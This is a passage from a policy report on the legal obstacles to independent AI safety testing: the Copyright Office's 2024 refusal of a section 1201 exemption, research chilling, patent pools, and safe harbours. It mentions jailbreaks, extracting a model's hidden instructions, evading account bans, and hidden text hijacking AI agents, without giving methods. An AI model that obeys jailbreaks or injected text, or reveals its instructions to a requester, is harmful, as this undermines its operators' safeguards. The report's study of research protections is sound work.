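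The Register thought the research itself was probably lawful under copyright law. She doubted that people using a hosted chatbot ever gain access to the model itself. If the tests did copy protected material, she found that all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers.

The Register nevertheless recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because the companies' control over their services would have blocked the research even without section 1201. An exemption would not make a company reopen a banned account, raise a usage limit or keep an old version of a model running until a study was finished. The Register could cite the researchers' own paper, in which Longpre and colleagues had acknowledged that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

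She also concluded that section 1201 probably did not apply to the tests. The law covers a technical measure only if people normally need to supply something, such as a password, to get access to a protected work. The supporters had named three kinds of barrier, and she considered each:

| Barrier | Why section 1201 probably did not apply |
|---|---|
| Account login | A login is a real lock, but most district courts have held that people who use valid login details are not bypassing it, even if they have no permission |
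| Usage limits | Users have to slow down or wait, not supply a key, and a researcher who slows down is obeying the limit |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | A nearly endless variety of prompts gets through without any key, and the service appears to process a tester's prompt like any other |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises the Register on exemptions, agreed about logins and usage limits but not entirely about safeguards. Developers often give a model hidden instructions and train it not to reveal them. The NTIA considers that a researcher who gets the model to disclose them may have bypassed a technical lock.

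The NTIA also argued that an exemption could help researchers even if their contracts still forbade the tests, because breaking a contract may carry a smaller penalty than violating section 1201. This is a fair reply to the copyright owners' lawyer, since someone might accept losing a $20 subscription but not risking a $2 million award. However, the argument assumes that section 1201 deters researchers, and the Register found no specific example of a project dropped because of it. She did not require evidence of an actual lawsuit or threat, but she gave more weight to the lack of examples because the legal claim itself looked so weak.

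She also worried that an exemption might lead people to think similar tests outside its scope were illegal, when they probably were not. Her other concern was that it would be the first exemption to focus on servers researchers had no legal right to use, where every prompt uses some of the company's computing power. That seems minor for a few thousand prompts, but a large automated study could be expensive for a company that offers its service for free.

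### Why some researchers welcomed the refusal

The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in October 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news" because the Copyright Office had said that common ways of testing AI systems do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* also concluded that the ruling had reduced the legal risk, though it gave less protection than supporters had requested.

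Researchers had reason to value even this. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, another company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, said that people had often used the law against security researchers and discouraged their work (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). A researcher can now show a cautious university lawyer a detailed government analysis of why the claim would probably fail. This has one advantage over an exemption, which would have been temporary.

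The Register's analysis offers limited protection in court. She repeatedly described the record as thin and stated her conclusions in terms of what was likely or unlikely, and a judge could side with the NTIA on hidden instructions. She said that section 1201 did not cover the use of new accounts to break a company's terms, but noted that she was not approving the practice. Her reasoning also does not settle whether a researcher who returns after a ban violates the CFAA.

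Plaintiffs have continued to use section 1201 in disputes over AI, though mostly against companies that collect data. YouTube creators have sued Meta, accusing it of bypassing technical protections to get videos for training (Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026*, 2026). In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi, which copies Google's search results, but allowed Google to refile (Techdirt's *dmca 1201*). These cases matter more to a team that wants to rebuild a training corpus from the web than to one that wants to question a chatbot.

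### The current round

In 2024 the Register of Copyrights invited supporters of AI research to request an exemption again if they could show that section 1201 was harming the research. Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026. On 28 October the US Copyright Office grouped the new requests and one disputed renewal into ten classes. Its summary page identifies the subject of only one class, the repair of devices that run on software, so the page does not show whether anyone has requested an AI research exemption again.

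Supporters of the new requests have until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Any new exemption should take effect in October 2027. If one of the classes covers AI research, its supporters will need the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024, such as an example of a researcher who would have run a particular test if not for section 1201. If they only submit another list of suspended accounts, they will probably be refused again.

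The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the existing exemption for good-faith security research, which the Register plans to recommend renewing. The exemption applies only to devices that researchers have lawfully acquired or systems they have permission to test, so it would hardly help a team whose test the developer opposes. In 2024 the NTIA asked the Register to read this exemption as covering at least some AI trustworthiness research. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for that change.

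### Does fear of the law stop research?

More than 350 people signed an open letter in 2024 that called on AI companies to protect independent evaluation from bans and lawsuits. The number of signatures shows that worry about these penalties was widespread among people who knew the field. It is much weaker evidence of how many tests the worry had prevented, because signing a letter is easy and some people may have signed on behalf of others without ever having changed their own plans.

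Longpre and colleagues describe how fear affects research. Some researchers waited for others to go first and then copied what had seemed safe. Some chose milder subjects, such as testing text instead of more disturbing images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know whether they could publish them. These accounts come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such research. Anyone the risk had deterred completely is therefore left out, which would understate the problem. But the authors were campaigning for legal protection, which may have made them more alert to examples that supported their case.

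However, few legal threats are known, and researchers have published a great deal of testing. The Register listed several studies that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without apparent trouble. The MasterKey team, which had difficulty with Ernie, reported no such problems with services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Even Longpre and colleagues thought OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

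But published studies don't show which tests nobody ran. The lack of lawsuits is also weak evidence, because there would be few if researchers avoided everything that might provoke one. Both sides may be right if fear affects what researchers study more than how much they study. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download and test them without risking an account. This shift leaves less research on the closed products that many people use, but it would not show up in a count of published papers.

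Biologists faced a similar question about patents. Walsh and colleagues surveyed scientists about their own projects, which gave a much better answer than a petition could. A similar survey of AI researchers would need to ask separately about bans and lawsuits, because protection from lawsuits would not prevent bans. It should also include people who considered testing a commercial model but decided against it.

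On the present evidence, bans probably impede more research than lawsuits do. Companies have imposed bans, and in the Ernie case one changed the scope of a study. The effects of legal fears are harder to trace to a particular project, but they probably matter most to small teams, which have no legal department to tell them that a claim would be weak and no money to defend themselves if they were sued.

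A single company writes the terms, runs the service and decides whether to close the account, so an anticommons does not explain this obstacle. Clearer law would let the university team publish with less worry, but the developer could still cut off the team's access halfway through a study. Asking for permission first would make a ban less likely, but it would also give the developer a chance to refuse, set conditions or fix the model's answers before the test began.

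## Pools and open-release rules

Owners who license their rights together on standard terms form a pool, which can replace dozens of negotiations with one. An open-release rule goes further by having everyone who joins a project agree in advance to publish the results, so later users don't need to ask for permission. Both approaches address the problem of many owners, so they are more useful for building and publishing datasets than for dealing with a single company that closes a researcher's account.

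### When a pool lowers the price

In the car park example, the green and red tickets are complements because each of the 100 possible drivers needs both. Merging the two sellers cuts the price of the pair from 66.7 to 50.

Now suppose either ticket opens the gate. The tickets are then substitutes, and each seller can win every driver by charging slightly less than the other. Competition pushes the price towards zero, and nearly everyone parks. If the two sellers form a pool, they can charge 50, and half the drivers stay away.

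| What a driver needs | Price with separate sellers | Price with a pool | Effect of the pool on drivers who park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tickets | 66.7 | 50 | Rises from 33 to 50 |
| Either ticket | Close to 0 | 50 | Falls from nearly 100 to 50 |

Lerner and Tirole (2004), in *Efficient Patent Pools*, worked out when a pool benefits society in the cases between these extremes, where patents differ in importance. They also studied a rule that lets members keep licensing their own patents outside the pool, and showed that it matters only if the pool would otherwise do harm. If either ticket will do, one seller could offer a ticket outside the pool for 49, the other would respond with 48, and the price would fall again. If drivers need both tickets, selling one outside the pool doesn't undercut anyone. A competition authority can therefore impose the rule without first working out which kind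 of pool it is.

Newspaper archives can be complements for one safety project and substitutes for another. An audit that traces a model's answers needs the particular documents the developer used, so one archive cannot replace another. But a team training a small model for an experiment just needs plenty of decent text, which many archives could supply. A publishers' pool could therefore make the audit cheaper and the experiment more expensive.

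### How genomics gave its data away

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to put new human DNA sequences into public databases every day. A 1992 American policy had given laboratories six months to release data. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily release to John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had worked on the genome of a nematode worm. Worm biologists had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work.

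People involved disagree about how much pressure the funders applied. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that helped pay for the project, called the rules a grassroots movement that the funders did not impose. *The Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Consortium* (Morgan, 2003) credits Sulston and Waterston with persuading the other laboratories. But Maxson Jones and colleagues point out that Wellcome and the NIH paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had data policies that conflicted with daily release, and had to make exceptions to keep their scientists in the project. Both accounts can be true, since scientists proposed the rule and the funders made it hard to refuse.

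Celera's genes, on which private restrictions held back later research, give the best measure of what open release was worth.

Drug companies then paid for open data themselves. They wanted a map of single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, because these differences can help explain who gets a disease or responds to a drug. Glaxo had estimated that a map of 150,000 SNPs would cost it about $250 million, and each of its competitors would have needed one too. In April 1999 ten companies and Wellcome formed the SNP Consortium. Holden (1999), the consortium's chief executive, reports that each company promised $3 million and Wellcome $14 million. By Morgan's figures, the consortium mapped 1.25 to 1.5 million SNPs for $44 million.

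That is about $35 or less per SNP, compared with more than $1,600 under Glaxo's plan, but the consortium was not solely responsible for the difference. *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000), from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), explains that the growing public sequence had let the consortium work much faster than planned. Public laboratories also joined the search.

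The companies had selfish reasons to publish. Morgan says sharing the map only among themselves could have broken American competition law. They also feared that an outsider might download the data, patent something based on them and charge the companies for using their own map. The consortium therefore filed provisional patent applications to prove when it had found each SNP, but never let them become patents. Members and the public got the data at the same time, roughly every three months. Despite these shared interests, the lawyers took a long time to agree on terms.

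The International HapMap Project, a $130 million public-private study launched in 2002, tried a licence instead. It mapped which genetic variants people tend to inherit together. To see data on individual DNA samples, users had to click to agree that they would not stop others from using the data and would share them only with people who had accepted the same terms. The licence was meant to prevent outsiders from combining the data with their own and patenting the result.

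The licence was free, but it kept the data out of other public databases, which could not make every visitor accept the terms. NHGRI's *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004) lists Ensembl, a widely used genome browser, among the affected databases. Share-alike terms can similarly prevent AI datasets from being combined. HapMap dropped the licence in December 2004, by which time it believed enough data were public to make the patents it feared obvious and therefore invalid. Medical Xpress (2007) credits HapMap's immediate release of data with the rapid growth of studies that scan whole genomes for disease genes. That is plausible, although cheaper DNA chips also helped.

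### Pools for medicines

The Medicines Patent Pool asks drug companies to let generic manufacturers sell their patented medicines in poorer countries. Unitaid, an international health funder, paid most of the cost of setting it up in 2010. The pool began with HIV and added hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 2015. HIV patients often take several drugs in one pill, and different companies may own the patents on those drugs, so a generic manufacturer can need several licences to make one pill.

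The pool lists the drugs it wants, negotiates with each patent owner and then invites manufacturers to apply for licences. More than 60% of its licences carry no royalty, and most of the others charge about 5% of sales. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) covers 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. When a drug entered the pool for a country, the chance that at least one generic company had a licence there rose more than fivefold compared with drugs and countries outside the pool.

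The pool might have chosen drugs that manufacturers already wanted. Galasso and Schankerman therefore compared its drugs with others it had tried and failed to get. They also compared countries just below and just above the income level at which drug companies usually exclude countries. Both comparisons gave similar results.

The pool had a much smaller effect on supply than on licensing. In a sample with sales data, which left out sub-Saharan Africa, drugs in the pool were more than seven times as likely to be licensed, but only 40% more likely to be launched by a licensed manufacturer. Manufacturers had to take a licence for a whole group of countries, then sold only where they expected a profit. The original companies also became less active in a country once their drug was in the pool.

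According to UMass Amherst, its economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang found that adding an HIV drug to the pool raised generic companies' share of supply in a country by about seven percentage points. This gain is real but far less impressive than the rise in licences. A library consortium could similarly overestimate its success by counting signed mining licences if few researchers then received usable files.

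#### SARS

The proposed pool for SARS vaccines should have been easier to form. Several laboratories sequenced the virus at about the same time in 2003 and applied for overlapping patents. In *Managing severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) intellectual property rights* (2005), Simon, Claassen and colleagues identified just four holders of the key applications: the US disease control agency, Health Canada, and companies linked to universities in Hong Kong and Rotterdam. All four were willing to try a pool. The World Health Organization's SARS advisers and the NIH supported it, and two law firms worked for free.

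Simon and colleagues, who were employees and shareholders of the Rotterdam company, called this an ideal case and argued that the lack of a market for SARS products would encourage the owners to save money by cooperating. The owners never completed the pool. The lack of a market probably also gave them little reason to finish, because the outbreak had ended and no manufacturer urgently needed a licence.

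Marden (2015) argues that genomic discoveries do not lend themselves to patent pools. One difference is that a video pool can use a technical standard to decide which patents a product needs. In 1997, for example, eight owners put 27 patents on the MPEG-2 video format into a single licence. In 2005, nobody knew what a successful SARS vaccine would contain, so a pool could not identify the necessary patents in the same way.

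#### COVID-19

In May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), Costa Rica and other partners launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) and asked owners to share patents, data and know-how voluntarily. *Make pooling work to end pandemics*, a November 2022 study by the Dutch health organisation Wemos, found that a few research institutes had contributed but no private drug company had. The biggest contributor was the US National Institutes of Health, which had licensed 11 technologies in May 2022 (Medicines Patent Pool, 2022). WHO reported that by January 2024 C-TAP had six licences covering 15 technologies. One licence, for rapid tests, came from the South Korean company SD Biosensor.

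Merck, Pfizer and Shionogi did license their COVID-19 pills through another pool, the Medicines Patent Pool, each for 95 to 117 low- and middle-income countries. C-TAP sought worldwide licences, which would have included the rich countries where companies earned most of their money. This difference probably explains much of C-TAP's failure, though WHO also mentions limited resources and the difficulty of building something new during a pandemic. Generic versions of the pills sold poorly; by the time manufacturers had developed them, vaccines had been available for more than a year. WHO's *Health Technology Access Programme* describes C-TAP's successor, which selects particular technologies and finds partners to develop and manufacture them, instead of mainly waiting for owners to volunteer.

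### Counting the patents on Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors wanted to give it to poor farmers. In 2000 a review counted about 70 patents, held by more than 30 owners, that might cover it, and the rice became a popular example of the anticommons.

Patents apply country by country, however, and only about a dozen mattered in the countries where the inventors hoped farmers would grow it. The company Syngenta helped arrange free licences for farmers in developing countries who earned less than $10,000 a year from farming. The patent owners gave up little income, since few of these farmers could have paid for a licence.

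Farmers still waited two decades. The Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blamed the regulation of genetically modified crops for most of the delay. Someone who looked only at the 70 patents would have correctly predicted a long delay but for the wrong reason, and observers may have made the same mistake about Moscow's kiosks.

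A safety team that faces a long list of rights holders should check which rights restrict its planned work in the country where it plans to do it.

### What made owners cooperate

| Arrangement | Who could press the owners | What the owners gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda rules | Two funders that paid for 90% of human sequencing | A head start on their own data |
| SNP Consortium | Nobody, but each member wanted the map | A chance to own part of the map |
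| Medicines Patent Pool | Health agencies and public opinion, weakly | Some sales in poorer countries |
| SARS pool (never completed) | Nobody | Very little |
| C-TAP | Nobody | Possible sales everywhere, including rich countries |
| Golden Rice licences | Public opinion | Almost nothing |

Owners cooperated when a funder could require it, when they wanted the shared result themselves, or when they had little to lose by sharing. The SARS case suggests that having little to lose is not enough if nobody is waiting to use the rights. Standard terms helped the Medicines Patent Pool deal with many manufacturers, and a reliable list of rights made the Golden Rice problem much smaller.

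Timing also helped the Bermuda rules and the SNP Consortium. Both settled what would happen to the data before anyone had produced them, so nobody had to give up valuable property. Commercial training corpora already exist, and the companies that hold them see them as a competitive advantage. No outside funder pays for most of a leading developer's work, so nobody can impose a similar rule on it.

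Governments could require open release of the models they pay for. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, with its weights, training code and the tools to rebuild its training data. The developers also respected website owners' current objections to AI crawlers, even when using older copies of the web. Requiring a similar release for every model trained on a public supercomputer would give safety researchers more models to study from training data to final weights, but the rule would not apply to a company that pays for its own computers.

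### Openly licensed text

The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and several partners released in June 2025, contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. It leaves out Books3, which was in EleutherAI's earlier Pile, and text whose licence forbids commercial use or adaptation. Leaving these out avoids the worst conflicts between licences. The group trained two models on it, each with seven billion weights, and they performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size.

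Nobody had to form a pool for the corpus, because the owners had already given permission to everyone. As a result, it has many scientific papers, government documents and old books, but little recent journalism or fiction. Some works may also have been posted under an open licence by someone who had no right to grant it.

The corpus would suit the university team's biology work fairly well. The team could train one model on all of it and another on the same text without the virology papers, then test both for dangerous knowledge. It could publish the models and the data so others could check the result.

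Permission would then be a smaller obstacle than money. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so training a model with seven billion weights on two trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A processor that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 58,000 hours. At $2.50 an hour, each model would cost almost $150,000, and the comparison needs two. The team could use smaller models, but they might learn too little virology for the difference to show.

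Even if it succeeded, the experiment could not show what data the company's chat model had been trained on, or whether the safety test had leaked into that data.

The Public Interest Corpus is meant to fill some of the gaps in open text. Authors Alliance and Northeastern University's library began planning it in late 2024, with money from the Mellon Foundation, to make books from library collections available for AI research. Books could help researchers study how models handle long arguments or material they have memorised. If the collection includes books still in copyright, its organisers will have to rely on fair use or get permission, and will probably have to restrict who can use them. The corpus would then be less open than the Common Pile but closer to the data commercial developers have used.

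### Collective licences

Authors and publishers have long used collecting societies to license photocopying and music, and some societies now offer licences for AI. In 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, added the internal use of works in AI systems to its annual licence for businesses. That same year GEMA, the German society that sued OpenAI, proposed a licence for music generators that would charge providers 30% of their net income from the service.

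A formula like GEMA's does not fit a university that earns nothing from its model. A minimum fee could end an academic project even if it were trivial for a large AI company. Societies could instead offer free or cheap licences for research, as the Medicines Patent Pool does for poorer countries. They would lose little income, as long as the licence kept researchers from passing copies to companies.

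Voluntary licences also cover only the society's members. Extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries have used since the 1960s, solves much of this problem. Once a society represents enough owners of a certain kind of work, the law lets it license the works of non-members too, unless they object. Norway's National Library, which could hardly have traced every author or heir, used such an agreement to put most Norwegian books published before 2001 online for readers in Norway.

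The main advantage of an extended licence is that an owner who never replies no longer blocks the project. If 100 owners each have a 1% chance of refusing, a project that needs permission from all of them will fail nearly two times in three. With an extended licence, the project goes ahead and loses the work of one owner on average.

Such schemes are politically difficult when AI is involved. Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended licences for AI training in November 2024, but withdrew it two months later after creators objected. The United States had earlier come close to a similar arrangement for books. A proposed settlement between Google, authors and publishers would have covered every owner who did not opt out, and would have created a collection of scanned books for researchers to analyse by computer. A federal judge rejected it in 2011, partly because he thought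 Congress should decide such questions and the settlement should cover only owners who opted in. The rejection ended the plan for the research collection as well as the commercial deal, although HathiTrust later offered analysis of its own scans.

### Compulsory licences

Under a compulsory licence, the law sets the terms and the owner cannot refuse. American musicians have been able to record their own versions of published songs this way since 1909, for a fixed fee. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed something similar for AI training. Developers could use any work they had lawful access to. They would pay a share of their revenue once they sold a product, so a non-commercial safety team would apparently owe nothing.

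The threat of compulsion can be enough to make owners agree. In 1917, as the US was about to enter the First World War, its government forced aircraft manufacturers to pool their patents because high royalties had paralysed the industry. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government publicly considered overriding Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, then reached a deal with the company. Simon and colleagues, who describe both cases, warn that governments could undermine investment if they did this outside severe emergencies.

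Many authors would also object to a compulsory licence because it takes away their right to refuse. A novelist who does not want her work to train any AI system may not see a small royalty as compensation for that loss. Her objection is weaker when a university only wants to search her novel privately for passages that a model has memorised. European law already allows such searches, and American fair use probably does too, so a compulsory licence with a fee could leave the researchers who do them worse off than they are now. The licence would help more if it let teams share full copies to check each other's results.

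None of these copyright licences would make the developer hand over its corpus or weights. Anyone setting up a pool of model weights would have to persuade developers to contribute their most valuable asset, as C-TAP tried to do with vaccine makers. Forcing them to contribute would require a disclosure law, and a royalty could not easily compensate a company for the loss of secrecy.

Developers have more reason to pool things that all of them need and none of them sells, as the drug companies did with the SNP map. Safety tests are an obvious candidate. In December 2024, MLCommons, an industry and academic group, released AILuminate, a shared test with 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that it keeps hidden from developers. Independent researchers could use such a pool without negotiating with each company if its members let them run the hidden prompts and publish the scores.

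## Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers who cannot get permission may still be able to work if a safe harbour protects them from punishment. A safe harbour can be a law that removes an owner's right to sue, or a company's promise not to use that right. Its value depends on who qualifies, what they may do, which legal claims it blocks, what they must do in return, and who decides whether they acted in good faith.

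### Drug tests before a patent expires

In 1983 the American drug maker Bolar wanted to sell a generic version of Dalmane, a sleeping pill whose active ingredient Roche had patented. The patent would expire in January 1984, but the Food and Drug Administration required test results before it would approve a generic, and approval could take more than two years. Bolar imported the ingredient and started testing before the patent expired. Roche sued, and in April 1984 an appeals court ruled in *Roche v. Bolar* that the tests infringed the patent. Under that ruling, a patent holder could keep its monopoly for years after the patent expired, while competitors did their tests.

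Congress changed the law five months later with the Hatch-Waxman Act, which lets anyone use a patented drug for work "reasonably related" to preparing information for the FDA. In return, patent holders can get up to five extra years of protection to make up for time lost waiting for approval of their own drugs.

The Supreme Court read this exemption broadly in *Merck v. Integra* (2005). The German company Merck had paid the Scripps Research Institute to study compounds that might starve tumours by blocking new blood vessels. A jury had awarded $15 million to Integra, which owned patents on related compounds. The justices held unanimously that the exemption can cover laboratory experiments long before any human trial, even on compounds that are never submitted to the FDA. The researchers need a reasonable basis for thinking the compound could work as a drug, and the experiment has to produce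 the kind of information the FDA would want. Basic research that isn't aimed at a particular drug does not qualify.

*Madey v. Duke*, the 2002 ruling that denied universities a general exemption from patent infringement claims, still applies to basic research. The physicist John Madey sued Duke University for continuing to use laser equipment covered by his patents after he resigned. The appeals court held that the traditional exemption for experiments covers only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry. It considered research part of a university's business, even if the research earns no profit. A Duke biologist could, for example, test a patented compound as a possible cancer drug without a licence, but might need one to study how the same compound affects a healthy cell.

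American law gave researchers broad protection when a regulator needed their results and very little otherwise. The regulator's need was probably not the only reason, since generic drug makers stood to earn a lot of money and patent holders got compensation. Germany exempts experiments on a patented invention whether or not a regulator needs the results. Still, AI safety researchers in the United States would have a better case for protection if a regulator relied on their findings. A law modelled on Hatch-Waxman could let them copy documents and test models for work reasonably related to reporting a danger to that regulator, and it could bind publishers as well as developers.

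### Security researchers

Computer security researchers won their protections over many years. In 2001, the recording industry warned Edward Felten and his colleagues, who had defeated several methods of marking music files, that publishing their paper could lead to a lawsuit under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They withdrew the paper from a conference and presented it at another four months later. According to HackerOne, security researchers won an exemption from section 1201 of the Act in 2015. When supporters of AI research asked for an exemption in 2024, they had no example as specific as Felten's.

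The Justice Department's 2022 policy on hacking charges defines good-faith research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", a definition that leaves out many tests of AI. Researchers must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says existing protections may not cover research on problems such as discrimination, inaccuracy and toxic answers. It adds that breaking encryption to study these problems probably still violates section 1201.

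Belgium has gone further for security research. Since 2023, its law has protected people from criminal charges when they look for security flaws in a system without its owner's permission. To qualify, they must promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and do no more than the search requires. The owner does not decide whether they acted in good faith. However, researchers need the centre's consent before they publish, which a safety researcher might find hard to accept.

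### The 2024 proposal for AI

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises that would cover tests for any kind of flaw, including answers that the companies' usage policies forbid. The legal promise would stop a company from suing researchers. The company would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the tests. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

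Under the technical promise, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake, and would not limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. This promise probably matters more than the legal one, since account bans have been more common than lawsuits.

In return, researchers would test only the systems a company had opened to them, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company should not have sole discretion over who had acted in good faith, so a researcher would be able to defend her conduct in court.

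The proposal covers only civil claims. In some countries, making a model produce certain images is a crime whatever the reason, and a company cannot waive a criminal law. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments write guidelines for testing whether models produce such images and, where appropriate, protect the people who do this testing.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published by Longpre and others in March 2025, deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so reporting it to one developer may leave many products exposed. The paper proposes a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports about all kinds of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a central body that passes each report to every developer affected. With such a body, a small team would not have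 to find the right contact at a dozen companies and negotiate a publication date with each.

### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that its customers can adopt to protect people who test their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). The statement covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is much broader than the Justice Department's definition. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections, and partly exempts them from its terms of service.

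The wording applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", so a team that published its results without telling the company might not qualify. It also contains no promise to keep an account open. The exemption from the terms of service would make a ban harder to justify, but many companies reserve the right to close accounts for other reasons.

HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. It says the two sides should look to common practice if they disagree, but it names no arbitrator. New customers get its older safe harbour for security research automatically but must opt in to the AI version.

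| Protection | Work it covers | What it removes | Who decides whether the researcher qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch-Waxman exemption | Work reasonably related to an FDA submission | Patent claims | Courts |
| Section 1201 exemption | Security tests on one's own device or with permission | Claims for breaking technical locks | Courts |
| Justice Department policy | Security tests | Federal hacking charges | Prosecutors |
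| Belgian law | Searches for security flaws | Criminal charges for hacking | Authorities and courts, not the owner |
| 2024 AI proposal | Tests for any flaw in an AI system | The company's own claims, and account bans | Independent reviewers and courts |
| HackerOne's AI framework | Tests for flaws and unintended outcomes | The company's own claims | Company and researcher, by agreement |

### What developers have promised

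In July 2023 many leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, they had kept this promise only unevenly, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibited platform abuse, which often included breaching safeguards and getting around bans. The place where researchers would have to fight a dispute varied by company, from Texas for xAI to Hangzhou for DeepSeek.

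Some companies have made narrower promises. The Knight First Amendment Institute summarized several developers' positions in 2024, and IBM (2025), OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic have since published their own policies.

| Company | Date | Its words | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2024 | Protects "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Unclear which tests count |
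| Cohere | Early 2024 | Allows "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" | No explicit promise not to sue |
| Meta | Early 2024 | Keeps "final and sole discretion" over who acted in good faith | Security flaws only |
| IBM | 20 February 2025 | Supports protecting "hackers engaged in Good Faith Security Research" | Security flaws only |
| OpenAI | 25 March 2026 | Pays for reports of "AI abuse and safety risks" | "Jailbreaks are out of scope"; the announcement makes no promise about lawsuits |
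| Anthropic | 7 May 2026 | "We will not pursue any legal action because of your research" | Good faith is "in our sole determination"; jailbreaks are out of scope |

The university team would probably need many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, to test what the chat model reveals about dangerous biology. OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, although it accepts reports of ways to evade a ban and of hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. For biological risks, OpenAI runs private programmes that researchers have to apply to join. Google also excluded jailbreaks from the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025.

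Anthropic asks people to email it about jailbreaks, but its promise not to sue covers research that follows a policy limited to flaws in its infrastructure and code. An older reporting programme, which Anthropic closed to new reports in May (Anthropic, 2026), also excluded adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne's record of the May policy does not show that Anthropic had adopted the AI framework.

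Companies have a practical reason for these exclusions. A reward programme for jailbreaks could attract thousands of reports of rude or trivial answers, and a jailbreak seldom has a simple fix. That is a good reason not to pay for every report, but it does not explain why a company could not at least promise to take no action against the researchers, which would cost much less.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have made a broader promise by signing the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their most capable models and publish the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings as a threat, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. This comes close to both halves of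 the 2024 proposal. But the companies set the criteria for admitting evaluators, so a team they turn away might get no protection. Meta refused to sign the code.

### Bills that protect developers

In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Several American bills have since offered a safe harbour to AI developers instead. The RISE Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect a developer from civil claims over errors its product makes when professionals such as doctors use it to serve clients. The developer would have to publish documents describing the model and how it should behave.

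Other bills would give companies legal protection in return for safety measures. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have protected companies from some liability if an independent organisation certified them, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In Illinois, SB 3444 would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm against developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also comply by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026).

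These bills might give researchers more documents, but their protections would not help someone who tested whether a company's safety report was true. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not outside researchers.

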